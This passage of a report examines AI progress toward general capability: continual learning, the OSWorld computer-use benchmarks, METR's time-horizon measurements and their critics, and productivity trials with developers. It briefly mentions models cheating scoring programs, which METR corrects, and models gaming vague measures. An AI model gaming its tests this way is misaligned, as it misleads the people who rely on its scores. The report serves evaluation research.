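Even a working method for learning on the job would be expensive to offer to individuals. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel says that companies run models cheaply by using the same weights to serve thousands of requests at once. He estimates that serving one person with a private set of weights might take over 100 times as much computing power per request. Large firms have enough traffic to avoid this extra computation, and small add-on sets of weights might avoid it for everyone, if they can hold enough of what the model learns. Pooling everyone's experience in one model would also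 be cheap, but a malicious user could then try to teach it something harmful.

### Whether AI needs this ability to automate research

Developers already have a substitute for learning on the job: they train models in the skills beforehand. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that hires experts to build simulated workplaces, with files and marking criteria, for models to practise in. A developer pays for this once, and every copy of the model has the skill. Patel found the spending hard to reconcile with predictions of imminent AGI, arguing in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that there would be little point in teaching models to use Excel in advance if a human-like learner were close.

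In reply to the June 2025 essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does, where people notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he thinks these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also thought that in 2025 models failed at most useful tasks for reasons other than not learning on the job, since agents couldn't yet match what a software engineer could do in three hours. Agents have since passed that point, so the lack of learning may matter more now.

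Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime. The largest training run so far used about 3,000 times as many. If models learned as much from each calculation as people do, they would already be vastly superhuman, so human-level efficiency is probably still some way off. Meanwhile, developers can make up for inefficient learning with far more data and practice.

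Nathan Lambert goes further in his newsletter Interconnects, arguing that larger versions of existing systems will develop something indistinguishable from human learning. The *Continual Learning Bench* results offer little support for this, since Claude Opus 4.7 gained slightly less from experience than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model.

Patel now accepts much of the reply about research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well, and he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. That implies a date for learning on the job earlier than his estimate of 2032. But in his answers to objections later that month, he says that the lack of learning still limits what models can do at work, and that they remain worse than people at almost everything. He expects a narrow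 AI researcher to invent the missing ability without first having it.

 

In June 2025 Patel expected text summaries to be brittle *outside* software engineering, and AI research is mostly software. Summaries may therefore be enough for an AI researcher even if they are not enough for a video editor. It is harder to know when the invention works. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replies that some good measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen.

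Models have made some progress on that measure. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after months of play, and that Claude Fable finished the similar Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Both games are decades old and guides are easy to find, so the models may have known a lot about them beforehand.

### What would count as a general learner

*Continual Learning Exam* sorts learning ability into five tiers. In the first, fixed rules determine what an agent stores and when. In the second, the agent decides this itself within familiar work. In the third, it can do so in an unfamiliar field, without people designing a new procedure, and keeps its earlier skills. The top two tiers cover designing research and choosing which problems to study. Current agents are in the first tier and show signs of the second. A general learner needs to reach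 the third, but many capable employees never do the work described in the top two.

A convincing test would give an agent several jobs that its developers had not prepared it for, with the same instructions and corrections a new employee would get. After six months, it should do about as well as a person hired on the same day, and clearly better than a copy of itself whose memory and weights the testers reset every morning. It should drop old habits when the company changes its procedures, and it should still be good at the first job after learning the fifth. It could learn through notes, weight updates or both, provided the employer didn't have to build a training course for each task.

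## Benchmark tests of computer use

The established tests of computer use give an agent a working desktop or browser and a task that takes a person from half a minute to a few hours, then check the result. No published test seems to follow an agent through six months in a job. The existing tests matter to the case for general AI because so much office work happens on a screen, and because they cover work outside coding and maths, where AI has improved fastest.

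### How OSWorld works

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The tasks use ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP. Nine computer science students took most of the tasks from forums, tutorials and how-to sites. About a quarter need more than one program. Thirty are impossible, usually because the program lacks the required feature, and the agent is supposed to say so. Most testers skip eight tasks that need Google accounts, which leaves 361.

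One task quoted in Epoch AI's review of the benchmark is to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above.

1. The test software starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset after each run, and opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice.
2. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot. Some agents also get a text list of the buttons, cells and menus on the screen, with their positions.
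3. The agent works through the usual cycle of actions and new screenshots. It might click on each blank cell and type the value, or write a short script that fills the whole block.
4. The run ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches the limit on steps, which was 15 in the 2024 experiments.
5. A scoring script fetches the final spreadsheet and compares it with the correct one.

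The scoring script checks only the final result, so an agent gets the same score whether it clicks through the interface or writes code. A spreadsheet with one wrong cell would normally score zero.

The human baseline comes from computer science students with basic computer skills who had not seen the tasks or the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of just under two minutes per task. People who use the software every day would presumably do better.

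Xie and colleagues also tested people on 100 tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark that takes place entirely in a web browser. People completed 88% of the sample, with a median time of 35 seconds. The full benchmark has 812 tasks, generated from 241 templates. WebArena limits agents to clicks, typing and some special browser commands, so success there is weaker evidence that an agent can use a whole computer.

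### From 12% to 90%

The best model in the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 with the text list, completed 12.24% of OSWorld tasks. No model working from screenshots alone scored above 5.8%. The models often clicked in the wrong place, repeated the same action or got stuck when an unexpected window opened. They did especially badly on tasks involving several programs, where the best scored under 8%, while people did as well on those tasks as on the rest.

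By July 2025 the agent CoAct-1 had reached 60.76%, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). That December, Aigazine reported that an agent combining GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 72.6%, level with the students. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% in March 2026, and R&D World (2026) lists 85% for Claude Fable 5 in June. The top entry in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official ranking from August, is Intelligence-Indeed Agent, with 90.2%.

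Part of the rise comes from repairs to the test. XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, spent about two months fixing some 300 problems that AI companies and others had reported. Websites had changed their layouts or started blocking robots, and some scoring scripts rejected correct answers. For example, one task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, but its script accepted only one way of treating the empty line between them. The revised test is called OSWorld-Verified. Agents also get more steps than they used to, and OpenAI's o3 model scored anywhere from 9% to 23% depending on the step limit. But most of the climb from 61% to 90% probably reflects better agents, since it came after the main repairs.

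XLANG Lab kept the human score of 72% from 2024 and did not test people on the repaired tasks. Clearer instructions and fairer scoring would help people too, so a new group of students would probably score higher. The agents that passed 72% around the start of 2026 may therefore still have been worse than people. Agents that now score 90% are probably better than students who have never used the software.

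### What a high score measures

Epoch AI reviewed every task in the benchmark when the best scores were just under 70%. It concluded that an agent with a near-perfect score could do simple, realistic chores in common open-source programs. A typical task takes six actions if the agent wastes none, and 5% of the tasks take more than 50. An agent could therefore score very well without being able to keep track of long work.

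Many tasks also require little use of the screen. About 15% need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and in another 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. An agent could therefore improve its score by getting better at coding, which is already its strongest skill. This objection is weaker now that Yutori lists Claude Fable 5 at 86% among the models that had no special coding tool. But Epoch AI saw some models install spreadsheet packages even without such a tool. An employer may not care whether an agent fills in a spreadsheet by script or by clicking, but scripts are less help with an old accounts system that only works through its own forms.

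About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the agent had to find a rental car from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but the script failed it unless it also chose noon as the time, which the instructions didn't mention. In another, the agent had to zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit", and the script would accept a zoom level too small to read. If a tenth of the tasks are still broken, a flawless agent would score about 90%, which the best system has already reached. The ceiling could be somewhat higher, because some errors make a task easier and XLANG Lab keeps correcting others, but the test has little room left to show further progress.

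Other tasks require guessing what the instructions mean. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether an instruction to align a text box on a slide was too ambiguous to follow. Guessing well is useful at work, but it is a separate skill from operating the software. Another tenth of the tasks rely on live websites, so their difficulty can change when the sites do.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

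An average score of 86% could describe two very different agents. A steady agent might always complete 86% of the tasks and always fail the others. An erratic agent might have an 86% chance on every task. If each gets five independent attempts at every task, the results are:

| Agent | Succeeds at least once | Succeeds all five times |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 86% of tasks | 86% of tasks |
| Erratic | Over 99.9% of tasks | 47% of tasks |

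Real agents fall somewhere in between. A company that wants the same report every Monday needs to know the figure in the last column, which is almost impossible to infer from an average score. Claude Fable 5's entry on the official ranking comes from a single run, so it can't show how consistent the model is. Other developers make several runs and announce the best one, which overstates what a customer would get from one request.

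### Longer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder test from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, addresses several of these problems. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the original. It runs on self-hosted copies of email, banking and chat services, so changes to live websites can't break the tasks. Two people completed each task before it was included, which shows that the tasks are feasible but is not a human baseline in the earlier sense.

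One task is an expense claim that is much harder than the simple hotel claim described earlier. The agent has to learn an old reimbursement system from a PDF, work out the right amount from messy receipts, and trace the order through email and bank records. It also needs employee details that appear only in a previous report. A new email arrives partway through and changes the task. The records contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to stop and ask, and a simulated user answers.

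The scoring script checks about 27 points per task. Developers usually report the average share of points that an agent gets right, whereas Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed in full. These figures can differ widely. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each of 27 points right, independently of the others, it would complete only 25% of tasks.

The website Steel.dev collects scores from developers and the benchmark's authors. These were among the main ones in late November 2026:

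| System | Tasks completed in full | Average partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | The benchmark's authors |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
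| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, on tasks that work offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Google, on tasks that work offline, best of three runs |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since the tasks and grading also changed between June and August. The two runs by Snorkel AI are probably the best guide to the newer models, because the company built neither model. Judging by those runs, agents complete somewhat under a third of these tasks.

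According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents forget constraints, miss messages that arrive while they are working, guess instead of asking, and submit work without checking it. These failures are now a bigger problem than clicking in the right place. Agents spend less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own mistakes.

Task length alone might explain the low scores, depending on how many of the short tasks are broken. Agents average about 30 steps on the original test and 318 on the new one, or 10.6 times as many. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the short tasks. If a long task were simply 10.6 short ones in a row, it would complete 0.835^10.6, or 15%, of the long tasks, slightly below its actual 20.6%. But if a tenth of the short tasks are broken and it fails all of those, its success rate on the rest is about 93%, and the same calculation predicts 45%. In that case, length would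 not explain why its actual score is less than half the prediction. The finding that agents often fail tasks that people find easy also suggests that length isn't the whole explanation.

These results support the view that AI's skill at messy office work lags behind its skill at software. METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks was 16 hours in March 2026, while agents complete fewer than half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which have a median length of 1.6 hours. This tenfold gap in task length is 3.3 doublings, or 12 months of progress at METR's recent pace and 23 months at the older one. The comparison is rough because the two tests score work differently, and OSWorld 2.0 is strict about small omissions.

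The newest models have been scored on a different test of multistep professional work, Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists under computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 59.3% for that model. In November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. That implies scores of about 64.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 59% for Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra also cost less than a third as much to run on the test as its predecessor. Fable 5.2's result excludes nine tasks on which another model took over.

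### Whether usefulness followed

Computer use did not quickly become a normal part of office work after agents passed the human baseline. In September, nine months after the first agent matched the students, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that using an AI this way was still not mainstream for most people. At the GPT-6 Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would be reasonable to call the model the first of the "AGI era".

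Nine months is a short time for companies to change how they work, and agents were slow for much of that time. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, and that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40. Low use in September is therefore weak evidence about how useful the newest agents will become.

The cost of agents and the need to check their work are more serious obstacles. Steel.dev lists an agent from Simular that costs $15.70 per task and completes 28% of them, so each completed task costs about $56, which is what a person earning $35 an hour is paid for 1.6 hours of work. That is down from nearly $200 with GPT-5.5, so agents may soon be much cheaper than people. But the user also has to find out which tasks the agent got wrong. For an expense claim with 27 details to check, that could take much of the time the agent was meant to save.

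Agents' scores on the original OSWorld took about 20 months to rise from 12% to the human baseline, a gain of three percentage points a month. Full completion on OSWorld 2.0 rose from about 21% in June 2026 to 32% by late November, or a little over two points a month. If it keeps rising by two or three points a month, agents will complete about 80% of these tasks in 2028. That would fit Patel's forecast for a small firm's taxes better than the Anthropic researchers' forecast of 2026.

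## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can finish

An OSWorld score stops being informative once agents complete nearly every task, but METR's 50% time horizon can keep rising as long as METR can find longer tasks. The doubling times in the argument for AGI by about 2030 come from METR's tests, so a flaw in those tests would weaken the case for most of the dates.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

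METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR publishes new results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also describes the version of the method it used until recently.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as passed or failed. The shortest take a person a few seconds. One of the longest, which Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis describe in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write software that matches up payments from different time zones and currencies. It takes people almost 24 hours.
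2. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
3. Each model attempts every task several times. METR's staff look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program, and correct the scores.
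4. METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the set contains about 230 tasks, but they fall into only about 80 families of similar tasks. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7.

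The curve has this formula:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The term (t/h)^b equals the odds of failure, meaning the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding. For a task as long as the horizon, those odds are 1, an even chance. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^b, whether from one minute to two or from one day to two.

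### GPT-5 as an example

In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong. These two figures determine the curve relating task length to success, in which the odds of failure on a task of t minutes are (t/137)^b. At 80% success the odds of failure are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so (25/137)^b = 0.25 and b is about 0.81. For an eight-hour task, the odds of failure are (480/137)^0.81, or about 2.8, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.8), or about 26%.

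The table compares this curve with the rule Ord proposed and later withdrew, in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human.

| Human time for the task | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.5% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
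| 40 hours | 9% | Under 0.001% |

GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and far better on long ones. Its 26% chance of success on eight-hour tasks is an average, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who needs the same job done every week would probably find that the agent either almost always finishes it or almost never does.

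The formula also gives a 99% horizon for GPT-5 of about 29 seconds. METR doesn't publish such figures because its tasks are too few and too imperfect to support them. According to a note for METR (2026), measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

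The 80% horizons have a milder version of the same weakness. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. When a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can become flatter, which may lower the 80% horizon even though the model is no worse at short tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish, based on how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the time an agent can work alone, but when agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the code would need less time.

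### From two seconds to a working week

The original paper estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Over those six years, the horizon doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 162 to 223 days.

By the end of 2025, METR's test set had few tasks left that the best models failed. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 revision, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

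The revision changed the results for existing models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. If GPT-5's success rate still fell as steeply with task length, its chance of finishing an eight-hour task would rise from 26% to 34%. Lower horizons for old models and higher ones for new models made the trend steeper, so the doubling time measured from 2023 onward fell from 165 days to 131, and from 2024 onward it fell from 109 to 89. The seven-month doubling time for the whole period stayed the same, but it depends heavily on models from before 2023, which METR had not retested.

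The table shows the best-known results since GPT-4. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the January revision. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting that March, so its current figures may differ.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
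| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

The intervals became very wide in 2026 because few tasks were hard enough to distinguish the best models. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is near or beyond the longest lengths tested. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were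 unreliable with that set of tasks.

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. They estimated that the length of task AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. The original estimate was seven months, but some news reports gave it as four, which made the trend look almost unchanged. Four months is roughly the post-2023 figure from the January revision.

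The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so METR's tasks are longer but their lengths are less certain. Paying three professionals to spend a week each on one task would cost thousands of dollars, and some of them would fail.

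### Tasks that need judgement

In the November update, METR also tries to measure work that a program can't score. Its staff found none of the models' AI evaluations useful, and people were better than the models at scoring philosophical arguments.

The models made some progress on evaluation design. Newsroom America reports that their work was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and that Claude Opus 5.5 now reaches "borderline above the bar". METR's staff still wouldn't use any of the designs, so the bar is presumably lower than what a good researcher would produce.

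METR can't calculate a doubling time from these results. That would require many judgement tasks of different lengths, each with a clear line between success and failure. METR has only a few judgement tasks, and an expert has to read every answer. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. The present data are consistent with models going from borderline to excellent within a year or staying borderline for five.

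Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, called the more creative tests a welcome change. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds from companies' own records that task lengths inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's trend implies. This also suggests that ordinary work is harder for agents than METR's tasks.

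### Whether human time measures difficulty

In spring 2025, Marcus and Davis admired the care METR had put into its tasks but called the vertical axis of its graph arbitrary. The time it takes to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on how long the passage is. They argued that one could put together two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would pass half of each. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes would then mostly reflect which tasks METR chose.

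The length of the time horizon does depend on the choice of tasks. METR accepts that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are about as long in maths as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that relies on vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

The choice of tasks affects the growth rate much less. The horizons from the two imaginary sets differ 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings. If METR had used the easier set throughout, every model's horizon would be 5.3 doublings higher and the doubling time would be the same. The growth rate changes only if the choice of tasks favours newer models over older ones, as the January revision did to some extent.

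The time humans take on METR's tasks also has to predict which ones are hard for AI. Fithian found that it hardly does for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, so a small improvement in a model can produce a large jump in its horizon within that range. The word "arbitrary" therefore describes GPT-4's four-minute horizon fairly well, but a five-hour horizon much less well. SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, provides some contrary evidence. OpenAI found that a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success rate. The METR author says he still doesn't know why.

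Marcus and Davis also object that software may be a special case, because companies have probably produced a lot of extra training data aimed at software benchmarks. METR answers with a later study that found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels. Nathan Witkin, another critic, replied in a comment on Transformer that many of the task lengths in that study are annotators' guesses and that its tasks are just as unrealistic. That makes the study weaker support than several independent tests would be, but it is still some evidence that software isn't the only field improving.

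The two sides agree more than they appear to. Marcus and Davis thought the technical paper was mostly careful and criticized METR's blog and social media posts for leaving out the paper's qualifications. The METR author has since written that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

### The people METR timed

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the data are too poor to support any conclusion. Some of the objections concern the tasks, which don't involve other people or agents. Few tasks penalize a single mistake, and their environments change little unless the AI acts. METR itself rated the tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, and no model in the original paper passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real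 work, and gives this as one reason an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job.

Models may also have seen some of the answers. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families from HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the tasks longer than a minute. Eleven of those 35 had public solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks without public solutions. A model that has memorised a solution can pass without the skill the task is meant to test. However, the rapid trend continued after METR added new and longer tasks in November, so memorised answers are probably not its main cause, though they could account for part of it.

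Witkin's most serious criticism concerns the human times. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and had about three successful attempts per task. The recruits often worked outside their speciality, and on short tasks they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the recruits.

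If agents' horizons are 5 to 18 times shorter when measured against people who know the project, they are 2.3 to 4.2 doublings behind, or 8 to 15 months at the recent pace and 16 to 29 months at the older one. This gap is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an experienced employee's work, but it delays the dates by only a year or two.

The pay seems less of a problem than Witkin suggests. METR paid by the hour, which rewards slowness, but gave the fastest person on each task a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time. For a task that averages four hours at $75 an hour, the bonus would be $300, while taking an extra hour would earn $75. Working slowly would pay only if that hour reduced the chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. With about three people per task, it would often reduce the chance by more than that.

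One of METR's choices makes the horizons too *short*. METR ignores people who failed a task, although someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take more than ten hours. ErnestScribbler found that counting these failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Witkin argues that METR overestimates the human times proportionally more for long tasks than for short ones, because a specialist can't save much time on a two-minute task but might finish a long one in a fraction of the time. The real differences between short and long tasks would then be smaller than METR estimates, and the real growth slower. This is his response to an objection he anticipated, that a uniform error in the human times would leave the doubling time unchanged.

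The size of this effect depends on the range of task lengths. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose specialists would be ten times faster on the longest tasks and no faster on the shortest, with the advantage growing evenly in between. The true range would then be a factor of 1,000, or 10 doublings, and each doubling would take a third longer than METR calculates. A doubling time of seven months would become 9.3 months, and the more recent 3.6 months would become 4.8. Even with this correction, horizons would grow more than fivefold a year at the recent pace.

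METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that errors in task times affect the recent trend more than the long-term one, because the times for most of the long tasks are estimates. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon grew from one hour to 16, or four doublings in about 14 months. If the estimates for long tasks are double the true times, the second horizon would be eight hours, so there would be only three doublings and the doubling time would rise from 3.5 months to 4.7.

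Witkin also points out that METR's published intervals treat the human times as exact, and expects the true uncertainty to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals for individual horizons became only 14% wider. That calculation accounts for chance variation between the people METR timed, but not for the possibility that people outside METR's network would have been faster.

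*How to game the METR plot* makes the simpler criticism that the original set contained just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which frontier horizons grew in 2025. A model could therefore raise its measured horizon noticeably by learning to do two or three more of them. This matters a lot when comparing two models released in the same month, but much less for a trend that runs from seconds to days. The METR author agrees that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

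Long horizons are also hard to define, because all of METR's original tasks are self-contained, while most projects that last for months involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year job alone, or only with the usual feedback from a manager. The METR author says there is no right answer, because none of the original tasks included a conversation with a person.

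### Why the trend became faster, and whether it will slow

Reinforcement learning is the most common explanation for the faster trend. Companies greatly expanded its use from 2024, and it is well suited to programming tasks with automatic tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and maths. It found none on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools and which has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before the new kind of model appeared, so it could have missed a change.

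If this explanation is right, the fast trend might have been temporary. Suppose a company spends 100 units of computing power on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 101 units to 110, an increase of about 9%. Doing it again raises the total to 200, and a third time to 1,100. After two or three rounds, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the company's whole computing budget. On this argument, doubling times would start to lengthen in 2026 and return to about seven months by 2027.

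The early evidence on reinforcement learning was mixed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours. He calculated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps. METR's revision five months later made the acceleration look bigger.

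The predicted slowdown has not appeared so far. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update is about as fast as the trend of 2024 and 2025, but the update can't rule out a slowdown that began this summer. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April 2026, a 3.6-month doubling time would give 42 hours in September, and a seven-month one would give 26. GPT-6 Astra's result of about 40 hours is close to what the faster rate predicts, but the measurement uncertainty is larger than the gap between the two predictions. It will probably take several more models to tell the two rates apart.

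## How agents perform on real work

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, while most paid work has neither. An agent with a 40-hour time horizon could still save a company very little if somebody has to explain the job at length and then correct the result. Researchers have tried to measure how useful agents really are by timing programmers with and without AI, and by asking whether a paying client would accept an agent's work.

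### Trials with software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Each developer listed tasks they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

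METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI now cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both intervals include zero effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

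Leaving a few tasks out of a study can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI would halve the total, from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, METR would measure a saving of 5%.

Agents also make working time harder to record, since a developer can work on something else while the agent runs. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the tasks and developers missing from the trial, and estimates a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate. The tools of late 2025 probably saved these developers time, but the trial can't establish how much.

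People's estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. Value can rise less than speed if people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the effort. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers had been in 2025.

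METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain for four months of progress. But a script's running time is unusually easy to measure, and the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with no AI.

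### Code that passes its tests

When a developer saves time by submitting bad code, the reviewer has to do the work instead, so METR (2026) asked open-source maintainers whether they would accept code written by agents. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. The agents had written them for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real problems from open-source projects and scores each solution with automated tests.

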